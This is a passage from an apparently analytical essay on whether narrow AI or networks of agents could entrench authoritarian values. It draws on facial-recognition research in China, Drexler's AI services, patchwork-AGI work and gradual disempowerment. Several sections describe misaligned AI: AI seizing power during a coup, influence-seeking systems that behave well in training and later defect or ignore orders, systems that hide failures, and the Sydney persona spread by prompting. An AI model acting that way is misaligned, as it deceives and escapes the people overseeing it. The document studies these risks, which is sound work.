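The same difference affects the risk that AI itself will betray the ruler. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, concerns how a small group could use AI to seize power. A commenter on the internet forum LessWrong argued that attempting such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI, and they couldn't easily use people to control it. The commenter had in mind AI capable of taking over a country. A ruler with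 only narrow tools avoids most of this danger, because a face-recognition program can't plan a takeover. But that ruler still needs human staff, who could plan one. With general AI, the ruler could do without the staff but would have to trust the machines.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

There is good evidence that narrow AI already helps the Chinese government curb unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local authorities in China bought facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether these purchases then reduced it. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 using GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police forces and other public security agencies had bought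 from facial-recognition companies. In one of these contracts, a city police department ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

#### How protest affected purchases

The researchers compared prefectures, administrative areas that usually contain a city and its surrounding districts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest and jumped afterwards, which suggests that officials were reacting to the unrest.

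But something else, such as a change in the local economy, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to separate out the effect of unrest. When people were protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped to predict whether unrest would also occur in a particular prefecture. The weather is unlikely to affect police software purchases in any other way, so purchases that follow weather-related unrest are probably a response to the unrest itself. An algorithm chose the best predictors from combinations of 18 weather variables. When the researchers used only the differences in unrest that these variables predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

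#### How purchases affected protest

The opposite effect, of AI on unrest, is harder to measure because places with more unrest buy more AI, so a simple comparison might make the AI look like the cause. Beraja and colleagues compared how prefectures with different amounts of AI responded when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest in prefectures that had already bought one standard deviation more security AI, and about half as much effect in those that had more of both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone didn't reduce the effect, which suggests that the reduction came from being able to identify people in the recordings.

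AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect efficient local governments both buying new technology and having less unrest. The researchers also found no sign that past unrest, which leads officials to buy more AI, changed how prefectures reacted to the weather.

A year after a police department bought the technology, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is direct evidence that narrow AI can reduce the number of people a government needs on the street, but it doesn't show that officials bought the technology because they doubted their officers' loyalty.

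#### How much the study can show

Some of these estimates are imprecise. The study reports four versions of its main result on unrest, each adjusting for different local conditions, and two are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. The researchers could treat the weather as random, but not the amount of AI each prefecture had already bought, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures might explain part of the result.

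News reports may also miss unrest that the state wants to hide. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that they found similar effects for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. These points make censorship a less likely explanation for their results but don't rule it out.

Even if the estimates are accurate, they cover only a few years in one country, and the systems reduced unrest without ending it. Beraja and colleagues say they are not claiming that China's political stability comes mainly from AI. Their evidence also concerns revolt from below, which Caplan considers the least important threat to a committed regime. If he is right, facial recognition could be very good at preventing protests yet do little to prolong the regime.

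A government that stopped every protest before it began might miss problems it needs to know about, and would have to learn about them in some other way. Some scholars argue that China's central government learns from news of local unrest things that local officials would prefer to conceal. Caplan finds that fear of passing on bad news contributed to terrible decisions in totalitarian states, such as Stalin's decision to ignore overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade.

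### Quarrels among the rulers

Members of a ruling group also have to fear each other. Several leading communists fought to succeed Stalin, and Khrushchev later lost power to his own colleagues. Surveillance can help a leader by recording who meets whom. But the head of the security service, who runs the system, sees the same records and can use them against the leader.

Narrow tools generally work for anyone who has access to them. A drone can check that an order carries the correct digital signature, but it can't judge whether the person who signed it came to power legitimately. The leaders could require several people to sign each important order, so that no single plotter could use the weapons. This would make a sudden coup harder, but it would also let a few signatories paralyse the government by refusing to sign, and a majority could still agree to remove the leader. The institution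 Finnveden and colleagues describe would have AI judges that knew its founding values and could examine an unusual order before anyone carried it out. With narrow AI, the rulers have to examine such orders themselves, even when the dispute is between them.

A value lock-in can survive a coup if the new ruler believes in the same doctrine as the old one, and automated security forces may make it easier for the new ruler to impose that doctrine. A coup matters for value lock-in only if the winner holds values outside the range that had been fixed, or if the fighting lets someone else take power. Narrow AI may therefore preserve a doctrine without making any particular ruler safe, as long as all the serious contenders believe in it.

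### Choosing successors

A regime would struggle to ensure that every contender for leadership believes its doctrine. Even a believer may understand the doctrine differently from the previous leader, and will choose the next generation of candidates accordingly. If a regime had an independent 95% chance of keeping its values at each change of leader, it would have only about a 60% chance of keeping them through ten changes. Better screening could raise the 95%, but the people doing the screening would themselves have changed a little.

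Life extension would make handovers of power rarer. Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer without ageing, but most dictators face rivals who can remove them. Stalin and Mao had no serious threats at home, and Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that they would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. A longer life is therefore most useful to a ruler who has already dealt with internal rivals. Narrow AI might help medical researchers to extend life, but it wouldn't stop a ruler's own opinions from changing over several centuries.

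Censorship could influence successors earlier in life. If programs removed every favourable account of life abroad, future leaders would grow up with less reason to doubt the system. But a country that competes with others needs some people who understand foreign science, trade and weapons, and its future leaders are likely to be among them. The regime would have to let them see what it hid from everyone else, so it would face Caplan's dilemma again.

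### Foreign rivals

Repression seems to have encouraged innovation in the AI industry, where Caplan would expect it to be a burden, and this might make the dilemma easier. Beraja and colleagues found that after a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost 50%. Many were commercial products with no connection to policing. Such contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting its AI. Police departments paid for new technology and gave companies access to large amounts of data, and the companies could use both to develop other products.

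This weakens his claim that repressive states fall behind, but doesn't refute it. China trades with the rest of the world and is not the closed society he had in mind. He also says authoritarian governments face only a mild form of the dilemma, because many provide reasonable prosperity and have less to fear from comparisons. Beraja and colleagues studied only facial-recognition companies, so they couldn't tell whether growth there came at the expense of other research. They add that the usual drawbacks of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful business, could outweigh the benefits. And faster innovation would not restore the beliefs of officials who had come to prefer life elsewhere.

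Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* divides the world among three totalitarian empires, and Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the twentieth century was. Officials would see no happier country to compare with their own, and each empire would only have to keep pace with other fairly stagnant ones. If exports of cheap surveillance systems helped more governments stay repressive, the world would move a little closer to this arrangement. That arrangement would still be fragile, because a single country that liberalised could start to make the others look bad.

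Narrow AI offers less help against military defeat, since a rival can use the same technology. Autonomous weapons make a state safer from invasion only if they are better or more numerous than those of its enemies. To become a dominant institution, a state would have to gain a lead that nobody could challenge and then keep it. Bostrom suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that a country or alliance that made a breakthrough in something like nanotechnology or AI might use it to subjugate the rest of the world and impose a world government. Caplan replied that modern communications make it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough to do this. His reply is more convincing for narrow tools like facial recognition, which companies already sell abroad, than for an AI that could quickly improve its owner's weapons, industry and science all at once.

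A world government would have no foreign rivals, so its officials would have no freer country to envy, and it could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks that stagnation could make the government more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. Stagnation would also suit narrow AI, which works best when new cases resemble past ones.

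Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He repeated the estimate on the economics blog Econlib (2008), warning that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could be preparing the way for this one. He admits the figure is a guess, but his conditional estimates show that he thinks the number of independent countries matters far more than genetic screening for personality. If the number of countries never fell, he would lower the chance to 0.1%, and if it fell to one, he would raise it to 25%. With cheap and accurate screening, he would put the chance at 3% if parents were free to decide how to use it, and at 10% if governments regulated it extensively. All these estimates are for an order that lasts a thousand years or more, while long-lasting lock-in requires millions.

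A world government could also lose its monopoly from within. If its leaders quarrelled and one faction took control of a continent, the cameras and drones there would work just as well for the new government. The world would then have two states again, and each would have to worry about falling behind the other.

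## Many narrow systems doing general work together

A government that relies on narrow AI still needs people to do what its programs can't, such as noticing new kinds of threat, passing information from one program to another, and deciding what to do when two programs give conflicting results. If engineers managed to build programs for these tasks too, the government might have a program for every job that Finnveden and colleagues assign to AGI, even though no single program could do more than a few of them.

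### General ability as a set of services

General ability doesn't have to belong to one machine, as the engineer Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks of AI as a set of services, which are tasks that systems perform for clients, such as translating a document or steering a car. A client can be a person or another program, so large services can use smaller ones. For example, a program that designs aircraft might call on others to model airflow, choose materials and look for faults. Drexler calls the end point of this process "comprehensive AI services", a range of services that covers practically every task, including developing new services.

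No fixed list of services could be fully general, because someone could always ask for something that wasn't on it. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with the ability to develop new abilities. People change themselves when they learn a skill, but a program that develops software can produce a separate program without changing itself. For example, it can produce a translator without being able to translate, and the translator doesn't need to be able to develop anything, so the general ability belongs to the whole pool of services.

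Drexler expects AI systems to gradually take over AI development. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing networks, choosing training data and testing the results, and none of them requires someone who can do everything. If AI can automate human tasks one by one, it can automate these too. In 2019, programs could already search for better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

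He pictures all possible tasks as a space in which similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers part of this space, like a tile on a floor, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. When a request falls into a gap, a slower and more expensive system trains a new service to fill it. If that system fails, an even broader and slower one does the necessary research. To find the right service for a request, a program could represent tasks and services as lists of numbers and choose the service whose numbers are closest to the task's. The online retailer Alibaba was already using this method to match billions of products and customers.

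These services are narrow only in what they do. Drexler's translator might use extensive knowledge of physics, history and law to translate, and he expects services to become superhuman eventually. So he argues that general ability doesn't require a general agent. His argument doesn't show that many weak programs, such as today's number plate readers, would add up to general ability.

### Agents that trade and delegate

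In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to AI agents. They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and asks a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first then combines the results into a report that none of them could produce alone.

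The coordinating agent in this example is useful but may not be essential. Agents could find each other in directories and buy the skills they lack, as companies do. They would need common rules for exchanging messages, and AI companies have already published some. Tomašev and colleagues think cost will encourage this division of labour, because few businesses want to pay for the most capable model when a cheap specialist is good enough. The network might become general slowly, as agents gain skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better way of assigning tasks to existing agents.

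People could fill some of the gaps, especially in physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the result a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, provided that the agents set the goals and coordinated the work while people did only narrow tasks. In a police state that uses narrow tools, the roles of people and programs are reversed.

Other researchers are working towards such systems. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Position* that agents with different strengths can be a more efficient route to AGI than enlarging a single model. *Holos* (2026) presents a system for coordinating agents across the web, inspired by the idea that AGI might emerge from a large network of them. Neither work comes close to producing a collection of agents that could run a country.

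### Coverage, coordination and adaptation

A collection of narrow systems would have to meet three conditions to do the work that Finnveden and colleagues assign to AGI. It would need a system for every essential job (coverage), outputs that fit together and serve the same ends (coordination), and a new system for each new job that appears (adaptation).

Narrow systems may more easily cover the tasks needed for lock-in than those needed for AGI, because a regime doesn't need to automate everything people do, such as composing music. It needs to store and interpret its values, collect taxes, keep the electricity on and defeat its enemies. Still, some essential jobs are easy to overlook. For example, a ministry may replace a clerk with software and only then discover that the clerk had been correcting errors in its records.

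Coordination can fail even when every system does its own job well. Suppose one program saves electricity by switching off equipment that is rarely used, and another guards a remote border with cameras that almost never detect anyone. The first might switch off the cameras. Engineers could add a program to settle such conflicts, but it would need information about what the regime values and how much.

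Adaptation is the most demanding condition, because nobody can list the future jobs in advance, and specialization may make it harder. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) cites experiments in which experienced accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one, and skilled bridge players adapted less well than beginners to arbitrary rule changes. A narrow program that has learned one set of conditions very thoroughly might have similar trouble when they change.

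The collection could respond by building new tools instead of extending old ones. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes groups of language-model agents that write tools and skills and leave them in a shared store, where other agents can use and combine them. But a new tool has to be ready in time. If an enemy develops a new kind of drone, a defence that takes six months to build may be useless.

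Building new systems can also cause value drift. Drexler's separation of development from use helps, because a finished service need not change while it runs, and engineers can test each new version before replacing the old one. But every new service needs its own description of its task, and a long series of slightly mistaken descriptions could move the whole collection away from its original purpose even if no single program changed its behaviour.

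#### An illustration with fifty functions

Suppose a regime depends on 50 essential functions, each with a 99% chance of working throughout the year, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 will work is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The regime therefore has about a 39% chance of losing at least one essential function within a year, even though each one is quite reliable.

Backups greatly improve the odds that all 50 functions will work through the year. If each function has a second system that is just as reliable and fails independently, both fail in only one year in 10,000, and the chance that all 50 work rises to about 99.5%. But the two systems might run the same software or draw power from the same grid. If one failure in ten also disables the backup, the chance falls to about 95%, so the regime is roughly ten times as likely to lose a function as with independent backups.

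A central checker could also help by catching faults before they do damage. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a group of agents whose joint output fails if any part contains an undetected error, and concludes that a central hub helps only to the extent that it can detect errors. In the version without backups, a checker that caught 80% of failures in time would raise the regime's chance of getting through the year from 61% to about 90%, although the checker would also be a 51st function that could fail.

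None of this helps with a function that no system can perform. If one of the 50 functions has no system, the chance that all 50 will work is zero, however many backups the other 49 have. The gap might go unnoticed if the function is rarely needed. With a 2% chance each year of needing it, the regime could easily last a decade without noticing the gap, but it would have only about a 36% chance of getting through 50 years without needing the function. A regime meant to last for millions of years will eventually need almost every rare function, so it can't rely on coverage without adaptation.

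### How well groups of agents work

Experiments show that dividing work among agents improves results on some tasks and makes them much worse on others. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software engineering and planning in a game. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and amount of computation.

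Teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, but every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse on planning. Parts of a financial analysis can be done separately, while each step of a plan depends on the ones before it. A single agent can keep a full record of its work, but members of a team have to summarise theirs for each other, which uses computation and loses detail. If this pattern holds more widely, a regime could divide tax collection among narrow systems more easily than its response to a fast-moving coup.

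Errors also spread less in teams with a central coordinator that checked the agents' work. These teams amplified errors 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times when agents worked independently and nobody checked their results before combining them.

This is only indirect evidence about narrow systems, because every agent in these experiments was a general-purpose language model. Unlike a face-recognition program, such a model can read an unexpected message from another agent and work out what to do with it.

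Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to worsen results on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. This gives builders less reason to use teams as individual models improve, and seems to count against the patchwork hypothesis. But Tomašev and colleagues have in mind agents with different skills, tools and prices. A cheap specialist could be worth using even if a general-purpose model could do the same job. The experiments didn't test a large market of such specialists.

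### Whether a collection has values

Value lock-in concerns the values of powerful actors, so it matters whether a collection of systems is an actor with values of its own. Drexler argues that it need not be one. Even if every service chooses consistently, the services together may not pursue any one goal. Some compete for the same work, and others have opposing tasks, such as proposing plans and finding fault with them. A client can ask one service to check another, which wouldn't be possible if the two were a single agent. And a program that always turns the same input into the same output can't negotiate with other programs or change its behaviour to suit their purposes.

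In that case, the values belong to the people who decide what the services are for. The services would work equally well for a reformer or a hard-liner, so lock-in would again depend on whether those in charge changed their minds or chose unreliable successors.

A regime's founders could try to use a collection of narrow systems to bind their successors. As a safety measure, Drexler suggests training models on a wide range of human opinion to predict whether people would approve of an action, so that other systems can use the predictions before they act. A regime could instead train such a model on its founders' opinions alone and design every other system to follow its predictions. The model could then do the job of the AGI judge that Finnveden and colleagues describe, without having goals of its own. But it would need competence in almost any subject, so it would be narrow only in having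 a single task. Anyone who could replace the model could still change the regime's values.

Drexler accepts that services might interact in ways that make the whole behave like an agent, even if nobody intended this. Tomašev and colleagues extend this possibility by drawing on philosophical work about "group agents", such as corporations, which may have beliefs and motives that differ from their members'. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the same idea to fully automated corporations made up of AGI agents.

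A group can reach a judgment by voting that most of its members reject. Suppose that a tribunal of three programs judges people accused of dissent, and the law punishes anyone who criticises the official doctrine in public. One program finds that the accused did both. Another finds that he criticised the doctrine, but only in private. The third finds that he spoke in public, but didn't criticise the doctrine. Two of the three would acquit him. But if they vote on each question separately, two find that he criticised the doctrine and two find that he spoke in public, so the tribunal convicts him.

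The severity comes from the voting procedure, so checking each program wouldn't reveal it. If nobody could change the procedure, the tribunal might go on convicting such people forever. The tribunal still wouldn't quite have a goal, since it wouldn't resist a change to the procedure. A collection of systems could preserve its own values only if some of them detected such changes and reversed them.

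### Whether the collection is simply AGI

If a collection of narrow systems met all three conditions as well and as cheaply as people do, it could do anything a person can do, so it might seem to be AGI. If it is AGI, it can't show that lock-in is possible without AGI.

The definition used by Finnveden and colleagues seems to support this objection. It requires an AI system that can do every task, but doesn't limit how many parts the system can have. They also say that future AI might contain few distinct individuals, and that they talk about agents partly because agents are easier to reason about. Drexler accepts the objection, saying that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. He denies only that general intelligence has to be a single agent.

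Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would deny that a collection of narrow systems is intelligent. They think that real intelligence uses a few general ideas to solve many problems, and that a huge assortment of specialised calculators doesn't do this. Kilov replies that people rarely apply general ideas in this way either. In one experiment he cites, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army and attacking from several sides at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. When nobody told them the story was relevant, only 3 of 15 thought of using several weak rays from different directions. Kilov concludes that if people count as generally intelligent despite this, a collection of millions of specialised modules could too.

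Lock-in depends more on whether a collection of narrow systems does the work than on whether it counts as intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's distinction could still matter for adaptation, since a system with a few widely applicable ideas might handle an unfamiliar problem better than one with many specialised responses.

The objection is right about a fully general collection, but a regime may not need one. Its systems could be unable to do many human tasks as long as they could do the essential ones. If the regime also kept society from changing, the systems would have to adapt to fewer surprises. Such a collection could fall well short of AGI and still do everything the regime required, though it would need to be more general the more the world changed.

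Even if a collection counts as AGI, it might be much harder to recognise than a single system. A company can test one model before releasing it, but perhaps nobody owns a whole network or can even see all of it. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and looking for clusters of agents that communicate heavily and stay together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists detecting such a distributed AGI among the gaps in its own plan for governing economies of AI agents. Governments that waited for someone to announce AGI before guarding against lock-in could therefore start too late.

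A collection of agents would also need different controls. To stop it, an operator would have to find every task its agents had passed to others. But messages and payments between agents are easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network, so Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI. They propose giving every agent a permanent identity linked to its legal owner, limiting which agents can communicate, and automatically halting activity when something looks wrong. They admit that many of these measures don't fully exist yet. The measures would also give a great deal of power to whoever ran them.

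### One controller, several or none

A collection of narrow systems comes closest to the institution Finnveden and colleagues describe when it has a single controller. A government that owned all the essential systems could give them compatible goals and replace any that didn't cooperate. Drexler thinks automated AI research could remain spread across many organisations, but that rapid progress might also give one of them a large lead. A government could also gain control by seizing the machinery that regulates everyone else's agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that anyone who captured this machinery could switch off its protections or turn them into weapons. For instance, a dictator who controlled the register of permitted agents could shut every opponent's agents out of the economy.

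Drexler also describes how AI services could defend a whole world order without a ruling AGI agent. Highly capable systems would first compete to design attacks and defences. The authorities would then deploy the best defences, with ample resources and constant surveillance, before any attacker was ready. These services would impartially protect everyone's physical security, including against hostile superintelligent agents, but he acknowledges that the idea raises questions about entrenching constitutional orders. A partisan government could use similar services to protect a doctrine from everyone who wanted to change it. Drexler's plan assumes superhuman services, so although it shows that a defender might not need a general agent, it doesn't show that modest tools would be enough.

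If several companies or states control the collection of systems, any owner of an essential service that nobody else can supply can stop the rest from working. Suppose one company runs the power grid, another the payment system and a third the software that directs the police. None can impose its values on the others without risking the loss of what they provide. Drexler suggests that governments might divide complementary abilities between institutions to make them depend on each other. This would make it harder for one group to seize power, but it could also protect values that all the owners shared, because a reformer would have to persuade every owner who could block a change.

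A collection might also have no controller. In a market of agents, each would serve its own client, and prices would determine which agents got work and which disappeared. People could still switch off individual agents or change their instructions, but others might take over their work. A reformer who wanted to change the ends the whole market served would have to change the rules and incentives under which all the agents worked, because there would be no ruler to persuade or overthrow.

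## Lock-in that nobody plans

A market of AI agents with no ruler could arise without anyone deciding to create it. A hospital might buy a program to write its letters, a bank might let one approve loans, and a ministry might use one to draft regulations, each because the program was cheaper or better than the staff it replaced. None of them would be trying to change who runs society. But if enough organisations made similar choices, people could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state, and might be unable to get it back.

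*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this possibility in detail. It argues that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that AI could remove that need. The argument doesn't assume a sudden jump in what AI can do, or an AI system that plots to take power.

### What institutions need people for

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible influence may matter more. Institutions depend on human work and thought, so those that fail to support basic human needs eventually collapse. The importance of this dependence is hard to see because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have often been cruel, but argue that even the most cruel depended on people, which limited how much harm they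 could do and for how long.

#### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has usually earned some too. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of this income. They would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

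Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complicated ones. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could do the more complicated tasks as well. It takes years to train a human expert, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions when they hire people, but few equivalent costs when they use AI. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. If students think AI will soon do translators' work, fewer will train as translators, and employers will have to rely on AI.

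In the paper's simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before machines can do every task. If this is right, workers might see little reason to object until quite late, and the harm would begin before AI met the definition of AGI.

The loss could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people might still be rich, perhaps because they owned shares or received a state income, but a shrinking part of the economy would serve their wants. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people might struggle to afford necessities even as total output grew.

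#### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues think of beliefs, customs and works of art as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A recipe or a way of settling disputes that helps the people who adopt it tends to spread as they prosper, while a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear when their community loses out to others. Harmful ideologies can still last a long time, but this dependence on human hosts has limited the damage they could do.

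AI could weaken the protection by creating, choosing and passing on ideas itself. A doctrine might then keep spreading among AI systems after ruining the people who believed it. The paper gives an early example that did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text became part of the training data for later models. People then found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

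Human culture might flourish even as it loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence in the countries where they live.

#### The state

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff public offices. A government that needs educated workers and motivated soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil need their citizens' taxes less, and can use the oil revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Their citizens tend to participate less in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies.

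The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, so strong institutions can survive a windfall. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work.

A dictator might automate the police to depend on fewer supporters. In this account, a democratic government could become equally independent of its citizens just by trying to save money or keep up with foreign rivals. It might still hold elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant. The law could become so complicated that citizens couldn't understand it, or challenge an official decision, without help from AI.

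### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can spread harm as easily as they prevent it. A healthy state might therefore fail to correct a failing economy, and public opinion might fail to correct a failing state. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their wealth to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing workers with AI would have a similar reason to lobby against restrictions, and would have more money for lobbying as they replaced more workers.

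Attempts to solve the problem in one domain can also move it to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and parliament responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People can then afford food and rent, but they rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their taxes. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI by regulating what they see and hear, it gains power over what they think of it. Giving voters more direct control would reduce that power, but would also give more influence over the government to whatever shapes their opinions.

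These arguments about incentives, supported by historical comparisons, make it plausible that losses would reinforce each other. They don't show how quickly this would happen or how often a remedy would work despite its side effects. For example, a state income with strong constitutional protection might leave people much safer than no income.

### Other accounts of lost control, and the AI they assume

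*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) offers a different explanation of how people could lose control. AI that learns by trial and error is best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can easily measure reported crime, but its goal is to prevent crime. For a while, officials could notice when reported crime no longer reflected actual crime and choose a better measure. As society became more complicated, they would need AI to find these failures too, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. The police might end up with low crime figures because their systems were suppressing complaints and hiding failures.

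He also warns that training might produce AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would have reason to perform well in training, because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. It might behave well for years, until a war or cyberattack caused so many automated systems to fail at once that people couldn't recover. There might also be no visible disaster, and generals might simply issue an order and find that their automated army ignored it.

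Both dangers could arise without a single AGI, but they require systems much more capable than number plate readers. Christiano imagines widely used systems that become better than people at persuasion and at managing complicated organisations. The systems that seek influence also understand the world in detail and can adapt their behaviour to reach a goal.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more weight on competition. "Multipolar" means many powerful actors with none in charge. In his main story, companies adopt software that can do their managers' jobs, and those that refuse fall behind. One company then develops software that can do engineering, and robots replace most of the remaining workers. The companies trade mainly with each other, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods for a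 time, but eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

In some versions of Critch's story, companies replace their managers first, and in others their engineers. Banks either fail to keep up or automate themselves. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards whoever takes the next step. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where the rest keep going if one wanders off and it makes little difference who is in front. Similarly, making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, might only let another company take its place. He suggests also reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

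Together, the software and robots in this story run mines, factories and building sites without human help, so they amount to the kind of general collection that Drexler described, even though no single program has to be an AGI. The companies build this collection by competing with each other, without anyone designing the whole.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh assumes the least capable AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her distinction between decisive risks, in which AI causes a sudden catastrophe, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms add up. Her accumulative scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Society could survive each of these alone, but together they weaken it until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.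 Surveillance programs and persuasive chatbots could contribute to this without being anywhere near AGI. But a collapse is very different from a value lock-in, because survivors who rebuilt might adopt almost any values.

Kulveit and colleagues describe incremental AI progress, which can still end in AGI. They expect machines eventually to outcompete people in almost every role in society, which a collection of narrow systems couldn't do. Their argument, like Critch's, is therefore a much stronger case that lock-in doesn't require a sudden breakthrough or a single controller than that it doesn't require general ability. The early stages require less general ability, since AI could weaken unions or reduce income tax revenue long before it could do every job.

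### Why the change could be hard to reverse

If people saw that they were losing influence, they could try to take work back from AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models a small version of this problem, in which people choose whether to check an AI system's output before using it. The model builds on the economist Brian Arthur's theory of increasing returns to adoption, in which a technology becomes more worthwhile to use as more people use it. People may then choose an inferior product over a better one because everyone else already has it.

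Hila writes the benefit that one person gets from a way of working as

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn

The terms have the following meanings:

- n is the number of people who work in this way
- U(n) is the benefit to each of them
- P(n) is the quality of their results, which depends on how many people work in this way
- C is the effort it takes, so P(n)/C is quality per unit of effort
- r is the amount each person gains from every user, for example because they share tools and work at the same pace

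Only the last part of the formula, rn, produces increasing returns. When people adopt the practice of accepting AI output unchecked, the first part has the opposite effect. As more people do this, unnoticed errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them, so quality falls. In the formula, quality falls from the start, although Hila also says that it may rise at first and fall only after adoption passes a threshold.

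#### An example with 100 analysts

Suppose a ministry has 100 analysts who use each other's reports. An analyst who checks the AI's work spends five hours on a report of quality 20. One who delegates everything spends two hours on a report whose quality is 16 minus 0.1 for every analyst who delegates. Let r be 0.02, and let the same formula apply to checking, where n is the number of analysts who check.

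If all 100 analysts check, each gets a benefit of 20/5 + 0.02 × 100, which is 6. One analyst who starts to delegate gets 15.9/2 + 0.02, or 7.97, so the others have reason to follow. But when all 100 delegate, quality falls to 6 and each gets 6/2 + 0.02 × 100, which is 5, so they are all worse off than when they began. Even so, an analyst who went back to checking alone would get only 20/5 + 0.02, or 4.02. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by making the selfish choice whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if nobody made it.

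Without increasing returns (r = 0), the benefit of delegating would fall as more analysts switched. It would equal the benefit of checking once 80 had switched, so the other 20 would have no reason to follow. With increasing returns, all 100 switch. To be better off than when everyone delegated, at least 51 would have to return to checking at the same time, and each of them could then gain by delegating again.

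The ministry could solve this by requiring everyone to check and by inspecting their work. But if the analysts had lost so much practice that checking now took eight hours, each would get only 20/8 + 0.02 × 100, or 4.5, even if they all checked. That is less than the 5 they get from delegating. The ministry would have to accept worse results until its staff had relearned the skill, which a minister who wanted quick results might not be willing to do.

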